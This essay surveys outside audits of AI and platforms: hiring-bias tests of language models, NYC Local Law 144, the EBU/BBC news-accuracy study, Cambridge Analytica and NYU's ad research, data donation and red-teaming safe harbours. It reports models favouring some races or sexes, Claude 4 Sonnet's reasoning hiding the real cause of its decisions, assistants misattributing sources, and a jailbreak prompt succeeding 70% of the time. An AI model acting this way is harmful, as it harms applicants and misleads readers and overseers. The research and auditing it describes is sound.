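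In March 2024 Bloomberg published a test of GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and the newer GPT-4. According to Bloomberg's account in the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, its reporters had noticed a cottage industry of recruitment services built on AI chatbots. They spent five months adapting the classic résumé experiment to these models.

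The reporters took real job descriptions from Fortune 500 companies for four roles: financial analyst, software engineer, HR specialist and retail manager. For each role, GPT-4 wrote eight nearly identical résumés, which the reporters edited to match in education, years of experience and last job title. They drew names from a list of 800 and gave each résumé one typical of a different group (Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female). They shuffled the résumés, in case the model favoured whichever came first, and asked it to rank them. If names had no effect, each group should have come first in about 12.5% of the 1,000 rankings for each role.

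GPT-3.5 ranked Black women's names first for the software job only 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most favoured group. For the analyst job, it ranked Asian women's names first more than twice as often as Black men's. No group was at a disadvantage for every job. For the HR job, it ranked Hispanic women's names first nearly twice as often as those of any group of men.

Chang (2024) notes that gaps of this size fail the "four-fifths rule", which US agencies use as a first sign of discrimination. A group fails the rule if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group. The rule doesn't account for chance. With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, a model that ignored names would fail it more often than not, because the rule compares the unluckiest group with the luckiest.

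Aline Lerner of interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews for engineers, reanalysed Bloomberg's published counts. Her article, *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, reports that GPT-3.5's results differed significantly from chance for the analyst and HR jobs but not for the other two. GPT-4's results were not significant for any job, although HR came close. Lerner's statement that the data contain no evidence of racial bias therefore contradicts her own table.

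Lerner's figure for software engineering is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If Black women's names came first 11% of the time and the best group's about 17%, as Bloomberg's percentages imply, 1,000 rankings would give a chi-squared statistic of at least about 21. The significance threshold for eight groups is 14.1, yet Lerner reports a *p*-value of 0.47. Either someone made a mistake or the two analyses used different counts. Both analyses support the analyst and HR findings for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, Lerner concedes that a larger sample might reveal a bias that 1,000 rankings missed.

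OpenAI replied that results from its models "out of the box" might not reflect how customers use them, and that businesses could remove names from résumés first, according to ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace*. The first point is fair, since Bloomberg itself had called the test a simplified version of a typical HR workflow, in a passage that FlowingData (2024) quotes. Removing names hides race and sex only if nothing else in the résumé gives a clue to them.

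### Adding realistic details

Another remedy in earlier studies was to tell the model not to let race or gender influence its decision, which almost eliminated the measured bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this still worked when the prompt looked more like a real vacancy.

The researchers used 111 real résumés from IT workers and varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They asked each model whether the applicant should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and they averaged the results across the four. In the simple version of the test, the gap between Black and white applicants was close to zero.

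Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when the researchers asked them to reason before answering, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

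All these gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones, and the smaller gender gaps favoured women over men. The phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page probably don't explain the gaps, because the researchers found gaps of similar size after deleting those phrases.

The direction is the opposite of what Bloomberg found for Black applicants to the analyst job. This doesn't show that the direction of bias in models has reversed since 2024, because the tests also used different jobs and tasks. One ranked eight people against each other, and the other asked for a yes or no about one person. In both studies, the measured bias depended heavily on the setting, whether that was the job or the wording around it. An outside auditor can try many plausible prompts but cannot know which one is closest to what a given employer uses. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that even their realistic prompts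 mostly lacked a detailed job description.

They also removed the names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. This result weakens OpenAI's suggestion that employers could simply delete the names, even though a college can signal prestige or region as well as race.

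Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter would not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations.

These tests show that the name or college affected the decision, but not how. To investigate that, Karvonen and Marks needed white-box access, so they turned to four open models whose weights anyone can download. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for inputs that signalled different races, and used the difference to define a direction, *u*, along which the model represents race. They then shifted each activation, *v*, so that its position along this direction was the midpoint between the two groups, *b*:

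*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

They made the same change for gender. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 3.7 points. The change also reduced the bias that came from college names. These results are good evidence that the models' internal representation of race influenced their decisions. An outsider could not run the same experiment on GPT-4o, because OpenAI does not release its weights.

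### The hiring products that employers use

A recruitment product may remove names, add its own instructions, or combine a model's score with the output of other software before a human sees a shortlist. It might not use a general-purpose model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, compared several general-purpose models with one built specifically for hiring.

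Researchers have tried to cover more of these possibilities. Brookings describes a test in which three language models ranked résumés by their similarity to a job description, as a search engine would. The test found significant race and gender discrimination across nine occupations. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes another test, in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés. However, the researchers still wrote the instructions themselves, and running more queries cannot make up for not knowing the product's prompt.

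Fortune (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study that used data from Pymetrics, a company whose algorithm recommends job candidates to employers. Pymetrics had checked for bias by pooling its applicants across all employers and jobs. The researchers instead examined 1,746 positions separately, as US regulators intend the four-fifths rule to be applied. In 10.62% of the positions, the algorithm recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most recommended group. Of all Black applicants, 30% had applied to at least one such position.

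Pooling can hide a disparity like this, as a made-up example with two jobs shows:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.67 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule for one group, yet the pooled figures look perfectly fair. Bloomberg found that GPT-3.5 favoured different groups for different jobs, which suggests that language models could produce the same pattern.

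Unlike the invented résumés sent to GPT-3.5, the real applicants in the Pymetrics data differ in more than race, so a lower recommendation rate does not by itself show that the algorithm responded to race or to something closely linked to it. A job with few applicants can also fall below four-fifths by chance. But the study describes what happened to people who applied for actual jobs, which tests with invented résumés cannot do.

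### Audits under New York's Local Law 144

New York City has tried to get evidence about real hiring tools by requiring employers to commission audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred them from using an automated tool for hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

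The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence. Two audits could therefore both comply with the law but examine quite different things. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits conducted under the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Drawing on their work at the auditing company Eticas.ai, they identified problems with the data the tests require, the reliability of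 those data, and the groups the tests include.

The public has also seen few results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues, who found nineteen published audits linked to the law in its first six months. Employers have complete discretion to decide whether the law covers them. A visitor who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law.

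This law doesn't require employers to fix a disparity found by an audit, even a large one, though other discrimination laws still apply. It therefore relies on publicity to pressure employers, and there is little publicity if most of them post nothing.

An employer's auditor may be able to see the actual tool and its results. Bloomberg could not, but it chose its own question and published its findings without a client's approval. An outsider running résumé tests on the employer's actual tool would have both access and independence, but Local Law 144 gives outsiders no right to run them.

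### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

Chatbots are much easier to access than hiring tools. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports on a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity.

Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free version of each assistant between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of questions and potentially 2,760 answers. The final total was 2,709 because some assistants refused to answer, some queries failed and some journalists were unavailable.

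A team of 271 journalists graded the answers, with the assistants' names hidden, on five criteria:

- whether the facts and any direct quotations were accurate
- whether the sources cited supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added a viewpoint that the broadcaster's own reporting did not contain
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

For each criterion, a journalist could record no issues, some issues or significant issues, or choose "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

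The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%. The assistants differed mainly in how they handled sources.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

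The accuracy column leaves out misquotations. With those included, 20% of all answers had significant accuracy problems, and the four assistants' rates were within a few percentage points of each other. Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest significant factual errors.

Some mistakes were basic. Copilot's answer to a question from the Dutch broadcaster NOS named Francis as the current Pope and also gave the date of his death. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and, on that basis, answered that according to GPB he had not.

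Press coverage often failed to distinguish such errors from missing links. For example, The News International ran the headline *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, but even an entirely correct answer counts towards the study's 45% if it has no link to a source.

### How the test's design affected the results

The broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants treated their journalism, so they began each query with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Most users probably don't do this. Gemini made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. Gemini often attributed something to the broadcaster named in the prompt but linked to another site or gave no link.

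The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction in words only, but says it cannot be sure of the cause. Asking the same questions without the instruction would have helped to identify it. The cause matters for the headline figure because the rate of significant issues across the other three assistants was only about 34%.

Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted these blocks for the test, so the assistants could read articles that they might not reach for an ordinary user. This probably improved some answers, and it made the test less like everyday use.

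The choice of questions also affected the average result. The EBU and BBC started from real searches by their audiences, selected topics that as many participants as possible had covered, and did not try to trick the assistants. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because the organisers had to settle the questions early, they included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

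The journalists knew their own coverage well enough to spot subtle misquotations that most readers would miss. However, their employers have a stake in the result. The EBU wants AI companies to give publishers more control over their content, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but not from judging all of them too harshly. Each broadcaster's project team checked that evidence supported the significant issues its journalists had recorded. These checks could remove false alarms but would not find errors that a journalist had overlooked.

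The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% in one set to 67% in another. Each set had about 120 answers, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, so chance cannot explain most of that spread. The EBU lists several possible causes, including the assistants' language skills, the broadcasters' websites and differences in how strictly the journalists graded. It warns against treating the results as a ranking of countries or languages.

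The test was also soon out of date. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters questioned it, but had moved to a basic version of GPT-5 by the time the study appeared in October. The only comparison over time comes from the BBC, which had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. In its tests, the rate of significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. That drop is too large to be sampling error alone, but the questions had changed and the first round had used paid versions of at least three of the assistants, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models.

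The company statements quoted in news coverage did not explain why Gemini cited sources so badly or why ChatGPT named the wrong Pope. Reuters asked the companies for comment, but its report, as carried by The News International, quoted only earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on the problem of models making things up. On its website, Perplexity claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, a different product from the free version that the journalists tested. The German broadcaster DW, another participant, quoted a statement that OpenAI had given the BBC in February about helping its users find quality content.

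### Tests in 2026 and the question of real use

DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU's members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures to argue for regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the figures described products more than a year old.

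A newer test had more favorable results for the assistants. The American broadcaster NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, to write questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The testers put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. For instance, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

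This does not show that the problems of 2025 have gone away. NPR and NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would repeat a known falsehood, and a chatbot can pass that test while misquoting a broadcaster or linking to the wrong article. To measure progress, someone would have to ask the new versions the 2025 questions and grade the answers by the same rules, adjusting for facts that have since changed.

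In the Reuters Institute's annual surveys, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a higher figure from Ofcom, the British media regulator. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries. These surveys help estimate how many people might see a bad answer, but they don't measure how many did.

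Real users ask follow-up questions, pay for better models, and sometimes click on the links. To measure the error rate in their conversations, an auditor would need a random sample from the companies' logs, with personal details removed. The EBU has made the more modest request that AI developers regularly publish their own test results for each language and market.

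## Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and the NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers who cannot get a company's records can ask its users to share their own. Two projects did this on Facebook. In 2014 an academic at Cambridge used a personality quiz to gather data on tens of millions of people, and passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook did little to prevent this abuse. In 2020 researchers at New York University (NYU) asked volunteers to share the political ads they saw, and Facebook later closed the researchers' accounts.

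### From a personality quiz to a political consultancy

Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that people's Facebook "likes" could predict their personalities. For example, the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019) links liking rap, George W. Bush and a romantic comedy to a conservative and conventional personality. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, wanted to use such predictions to target voters. It first approached David Stillwell, whose app had already collected a large set of Facebook data for academic purposes. Stillwell refused because of data protection concerns, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. Another Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, offered to do the work himself.

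Kogan had built an app for his own research. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this but gave existing apps another year, so Kogan's app could still collect friends' data when a new app could not.

In May 2014 Kogan set up a company, separate from his university post, and in June it signed a contract with an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica. They gave the app a new name and new terms of use. A survey firm then paid Americans a few dollars each to take the quiz and connect their Facebook accounts. When half of them refused to connect, the organisers added a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The FTC alleged that the app did collect each person's Facebook ID, which links to their profile, along with the names, birth dates, locations and likes of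 their friends.

Kogan used the quiz answers to train a model that could predict personality from likes alone, then applied it to the quiz takers' friends, who had never seen the quiz. He matched the scores to voter records and sent them to Cambridge Analytica. The SEC (2019), the US financial markets regulator, says that under a second contract Cambridge Analytica paid Kogan's company £200,000, and that he provided names, birth dates, locations and some likes along with the scores. He also gave data on about 30 million people to another company, which the SEC does not name.

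Estimates of the number of people affected vary because they count different things. The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 Americans who used the app and 50 to 65 million of their friends, so each user exposed roughly 200 other people. The ICO put the number of app users at up to 320,000. Facebook's often-quoted total of 87 million was an upper limit. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*, the company admitted that it did not know exactly how many people the app had affected. Kogan passed data on about 30 million people to Cambridge Analytica.

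It is less clear what Cambridge Analytica gained. The ICO (2020) examined the company's computers and concluded that most of its models came from off-the-shelf tools, and that the company's staff had worried about their leaders' claims of influence. The case is much better evidence of a privacy failure than of a swayed election.

### Why Facebook's rules failed

In its first public account, Facebook (2018) maintained that Kogan had obtained the data legitimately and broken the rules only by passing it on. That claim holds only if the friends' privacy settings counted as consent. In a complaint against Facebook, the Department of Justice (2019) pointed out that the default settings shared most of this data with friends' apps. Users could opt out, but the setting was on a page about apps, away from the main privacy controls, and very few people changed it.

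Facebook's rules allowed developers to request only the data that their app needed or that improved it for users. Developers could not sell data or transfer it to a data broker, even in anonymous form. Kogan had agreed to these rules when he registered his app.

According to the Department of Justice, Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access. Software checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but nobody checked the policy's contents. In 2013 Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising and asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data. When developers broke the rules, Facebook based the penalties partly on how much they were worth to the company. An earlier FTC order required an outside assessor to review Facebook's privacy programme every two years, but Facebook did not tell the assessor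 that it set penalties this way. Once data had left the platform, Facebook could not trace where most of it had gone.

Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, when *The Guardian* reported it, and told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. Both at first admitted to sharing only personality scores. Six months later Kogan certified that he had deleted everything, but disclosed in the same document that he had also handed over names, birth dates and likes. Cambridge Analytica certified deletion in 2017. The ICO later found personal Gmail accounts and servers holding data that appeared to come from Kogan's company or Cambridge Analytica. More than 30 Facebook employees knew that Kogan had broken the rules, yet the company did not tell the public until March 2018.

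The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum at the time. LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports that the FTC unanimously found in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users. Facebook had agreed earlier that year to pay the FTC $5 billion and accept stricter oversight. Benton Institute's *The FTC Fines Facebook* notes that the new order required Facebook to cut off developers who failed to justify their need for specific user data. Facebook relied on this order when it acted against NYU.

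### What NYU's extension collected

After criticism of political advertising in the 2016 US election, Facebook opened a public archive of ads. It listed who had paid for each ad, when it ran and where people had seen it, but not how the advertiser had chosen its audience. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student at NYU, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor, tried to collect this missing information with a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the ads that volunteers saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them those ads. The ads went into a public database, the Ad Observatory, which opened in September 2020. By late October more than 6,500 people had joined the project, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020).

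Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and consent screens twice, according to its *Documentation of Privacy Review for AdObserver*. The second review was in October 2020. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Volunteers could add details such as their age group, which the extension did not share by default, and could look up everything it had collected from them. Mozilla was not a neutral reviewer, since it campaigned for more openness from platforms and complained that Facebook had blocked one of its own tools in 2019. But the extension's code was public, so anyone who doubted the review could check it.

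In a statement quoted by Verdict, Edelson said the team had found that the ad archive had systemic flaws, that some political ads contained misinformation, and that Facebook appeared to amplify partisan misinformation. Some of this work relied on Facebook's own research tools, so the findings did not come from the volunteers' data alone. The volunteers were probably not typical Facebook users. Their data could prove that an ad had run and show whom it had targeted, but not how many people across the country had seen it.

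Data from users can also show whether a company has kept its promises. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, collected data through its Citizen Browser project and found that Facebook continued to recommend political groups after telling Congress it would not.

### The demand, the closed accounts and the FTC's reply

On 16 October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that NYU switch off the extension and delete its data by 30 November. Otherwise, the researchers might face "additional enforcement action", according to the email quoted in NYU Local's *Facebook Demands Shutdown of NYU Research on Political Ads Targeting*. The researchers continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts, apps and access to its research tools. The extension ran in volunteers' browsers, and its page in Mozilla's add-on store lists an update as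 late as November 2022.

Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. Clark wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems, collected usernames, links to profiles and other material, some of it not public, and gathered data about people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the team before the launch and set a deadline that fell after the election. It had also offered the researchers its own data set on election ad targeting, which they turned down. Clark added that the company was acting "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

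McCoy replied, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Clark's post had not given an example of the extension exposing anyone's personal information, and US senators pressed Facebook for its evidence in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2021).

According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook soon clarified that the researchers had breached not the FTC's order but Facebook's own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order. The FTC still objected to the original statement. On 5 August, Samuel Levine, acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order did not prevent exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest" (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding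 FTC Consent Decree*). He added that he hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

Levine's letter settled less than some descriptions of it suggest. Levine confirmed that the order had not forced Facebook to close the accounts, but he did not say that the extension was safe or tell Facebook to restore the accounts. He wrote that resolving such disputes was not the agency's role.

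### The case for Facebook

Facebook's better argument, though not the one it led with, concerned the privacy of volunteers' friends. A browser extension like Ad Observer needs permission to "Read and change your data on all facebook.com sites". Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics*, from October 2020, points out that this covers everything on a volunteer's screen, including friends' posts. Only the volunteers had agreed to this. Some critics who had blamed Facebook for trusting Cambridge Analytica's signed promises now expected it to trust NYU's.

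NYU's reputation did not guarantee that its researchers would handle data responsibly, because Kogan had also come from a respected university, as Techdirt (2020) noted. Public code is a better guarantee, but extensions change, so Mozilla's review in October 2020 could not show that the version running in August 2021 was safe.

Facebook also had a reason to want one rule on scraping for everybody. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had scraped photos from Facebook and other sites to build a tool that it sold to the police. If there were an exception for good causes, someone would have to decide which causes are good, and any company that wanted the data could describe its work as research.

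These points justify checking the extension carefully, and again after each update, but not banning it outright. The friends' privacy depends on what data left the volunteers' browsers, which an engineer could find out by reading the code and inspecting the traffic. With Kogan, Facebook had relied on his word about what happened to data already on his servers.

The data set that Facebook offered as an alternative was useful and may well have been more comprehensive, as Clark claimed. But it was no substitute for the extension, because researchers who suspect that a company's archive is incomplete cannot check it with more data from the same company. Even Stratechery, which thought Facebook was right in principle, wrote that it should have waited until after the election and offered the researchers an API before sending any demand. Stratechery also doubted that US computer-access law would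 let Facebook stop the extension.

### Safeguards that separate the two cases

| | Kogan's app | NYU's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data, and did they agree? | Quiz-takers, after a false promise, and friends, who were not asked | Volunteers, who agreed, and advertisers, who were not asked |
| What did it collect? | Names, birth dates, locations, likes | Ads, their targeting and optional details about the volunteer |
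| Who received the data? | Cambridge Analytica and at least one other company | Anyone, through a public database of ads |
| Who checked it? | Nobody, until a newspaper reported the transfer | Mozilla |
| Who decided on access? | Facebook | Facebook |

Everyone whose private information is in the data has to consent, not only the person who installs the tool. Kogan's data on the quiz-takers' friends fails this test. His data on the quiz-takers themselves also fails, because the app deceived them. If McCoy was right about the advertisers, NYU's data passes, since a political ad is a public act. An individual who paid for a single ad under their own name would be a harder case.

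The second safeguard is to collect only what the research needs. Facebook had such a rule in 2014, but its systems still gave friends' data to apps whose developers had not shown any need for it. Technical limits are more dependable than rules. Once the API stopped returning friends' data, an app could not collect that data through it, whatever the developer intended. Collecting little matters even more for a public database like NYU's, because nobody can control where published data goes. The researchers therefore have to leave out anything that would be unsafe to publish.

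When researchers hold private data, someone needs to check that they obey any ban on passing it on. Facebook's deletion certificates were a poor check because the people who had broken the rules signed them. The ICO found the surviving copies only after searching premises and seizing computers. Less drastic options include inspections agreed in advance and secure data rooms, where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. Whoever checks should also ask who is paying for the work. Kogan did his through a private company, so approval of his academic research would have revealed little about it.

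The audited company should not make the final decision, because it can have reasons to be too lenient as well as too strict. In 2013 Facebook stood to gain from indulging developers who bought its ads. By 2021 it had an interest in stopping researchers who publicised its faults. *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, published by Tech Policy Press, draws on years of discussions with Facebook employees and concludes that the company also weighed the effects of such research on its reputation and finances. This doesn't prove bad faith towards NYU, but even if privacy was Facebook's only motive, outsiders could not confirm that. An independent body with powers like those of Pasquale's proposed council could have examined the extension, ordered changes and published its reasons, but the United States had no such body in 2021.

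### Donating conversations with chatbots

The volunteer method may be even more useful for chatbots, because conversations with them are private. Researchers can ask ChatGPT their own questions, as the EBU's broadcasters did, but they cannot see what other people ask. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Nicholas (2024) argues that governments are therefore regulating AI without knowing which of its possible harms are common.

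Nicholas gives the example of chatbots that sent American voters to the wrong polling places. After researchers reported this kind of error, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. This blocked some helpful answers as well as wrong ones. Outsiders did not know how many people had asked Gemini about voting or what they had asked, so they could not tell whether the change did more good than harm.

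One solution is data donation, in which users choose to share records of their own activity with researchers. Nicholas describes three ways to do it:

- Through an API, a user logs in and permits a research project to fetch their conversations. This is easy for both sides, but the company decides what the API returns.
- With a download, the user exports their history and sends it to the researchers. European and Californian law give people rights to their own data, which makes this harder for a company to block. The export option is often hard to find, though, and people may share more than they meant to.
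- With a browser extension, researchers need only the user's permission. But an extension can stop working when the company redesigns its site, it is hard to adapt for phone apps, and it may put the researchers in legal danger.

In August 2024, no major AI company offered an API for donating conversations. Users could download their chats from ChatGPT but not from Gemini, Claude, Grok or Microsoft's chatbot.

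Researchers had already found ways around this. Through a tool on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, the WildChat project gave people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their conversations. When users tried a publicly known prompt for getting past the safety rules, it worked 70% of the time. Another team collected nearly 100,000 conversations that people had posted through ShareGPT, a tool for sharing ChatGPT chats, and used them to see where standard AI tests differ from real use.

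Such samples are not representative. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users ask it about elections, and that these users are three times as likely as others to donate their conversations. They would make up almost 6% of donors, and recruiting ten times as many donors would not correct the error. WildChat has a similar problem, since people who know that researchers will read their messages may avoid personal subjects. Donated conversations can show that a harm occurs and how, but estimating how often it occurs requires a random sample, or at least enough information about all users to reweight the donors.

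Privacy is also harder to protect with chatbots than with ads. People ask chatbots about their health, their sex lives and confidential work. They also paste in other people's emails and personal details, so one person's donated conversations can expose colleagues or relatives who never agreed to it, much as Kogan's quiz-takers exposed their friends. Researchers could reduce this risk by having donors choose which conversations to share and by removing names on the donor's device before anything is sent.

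AI companies also worry that a competitor could pose as a researcher and use donated data to train a rival model. Researchers at Berkeley trained an open model on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations for about $300 and reported that it came close to OpenAI's models. This risk is a reason to vet recipients and forbid them from training models on the data, but those conditions need enforcement, as Facebook's did.

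Nicholas wants AI companies to build donation APIs, approve projects that use them, and let users withdraw at any time. Companies should not be able to veto publication or reject research because it might embarrass them. He suggests using public criteria and neutral third parties to help approve projects. The NYU case makes the third parties look essential. If the company alone approves projects, it can reject an awkward one on privacy grounds, and nobody outside can judge whether the reason is genuine.

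Nicholas also recommends that companies publish statistics on how people use chatbots in areas such as health, finance and education, and that they run trials of sharing logs directly with researchers. Published statistics carry little privacy risk, but the company controls what goes into them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of how people use their chatbots, based on large samples of conversations. These studies avoid the bias of volunteer samples, but outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the original conversations or use them to answer a different question. He adds that social media companies should label AI-generated posts in the data they give researchers and let users export their chats with any chatbots on the platform.

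In his remaining proposals, Nicholas asks lawmakers to encourage reports on high-risk uses and to protect researchers who collect donated data in good faith, including by scraping. He notes that Facebook also shut down a project in which volunteers for the research group AlgorithmWatch shared what Instagram recommended to them, and that it cited European privacy law as a reason. To remove that argument, he would assure AI companies that they will not be liable if they allow a donation tool and the data is later mishandled. That seems fair to the companies, but donors would then need a clear legal claim against researchers who mishandle their data.

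## The proposal for a safe harbour for AI researchers

Facebook closed the NYU researchers' accounts for breaking its terms, and an AI company can do the same to anyone who tests its chatbot. A safe harbour would limit that power. In computer security, the term means a company's promise not to sue people who look for flaws in its systems, as long as they follow set rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies extend this promise to research on harmful outputs, and also promise not to close the researchers' accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term differently, to mean lighter penalties for companies that audit themselves and report what they find.

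### Why safety testing looks like misuse

AI companies forbid users to generate material such as hate speech, misinformation and abusive images. Researchers have to request this material to find out whether a model will produce it anyway. This is part of red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. The company sees only an account that keeps requesting forbidden material. Suppose 10,000 accounts do this in a month and 200 belong to researchers. If the company closes them all, it makes the right decision 98% of the time but shuts out every researcher.

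Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how many cases there were or whether the companies had good reasons. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning and gave no refunds, so the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from returning. Midjourney told users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

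A rule can deter research even if a company rarely enforces it. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, yet researchers described choosing milder topics, waiting to see what happened to whoever went first, and showing their results only to close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. It may understate the problem because it leaves out anyone who gave up the research altogether, but it may also overstate it because the participants wanted the companies to change their rules.

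Much of the research focused on models from Meta and OpenAI. Researchers could download Meta's Llama models and test them on their own machines without risking the loss of an account, while OpenAI's models were capable, widely used and easy to query. Other companies' models probably received less scrutiny as a result.

### What US computer-access law allows

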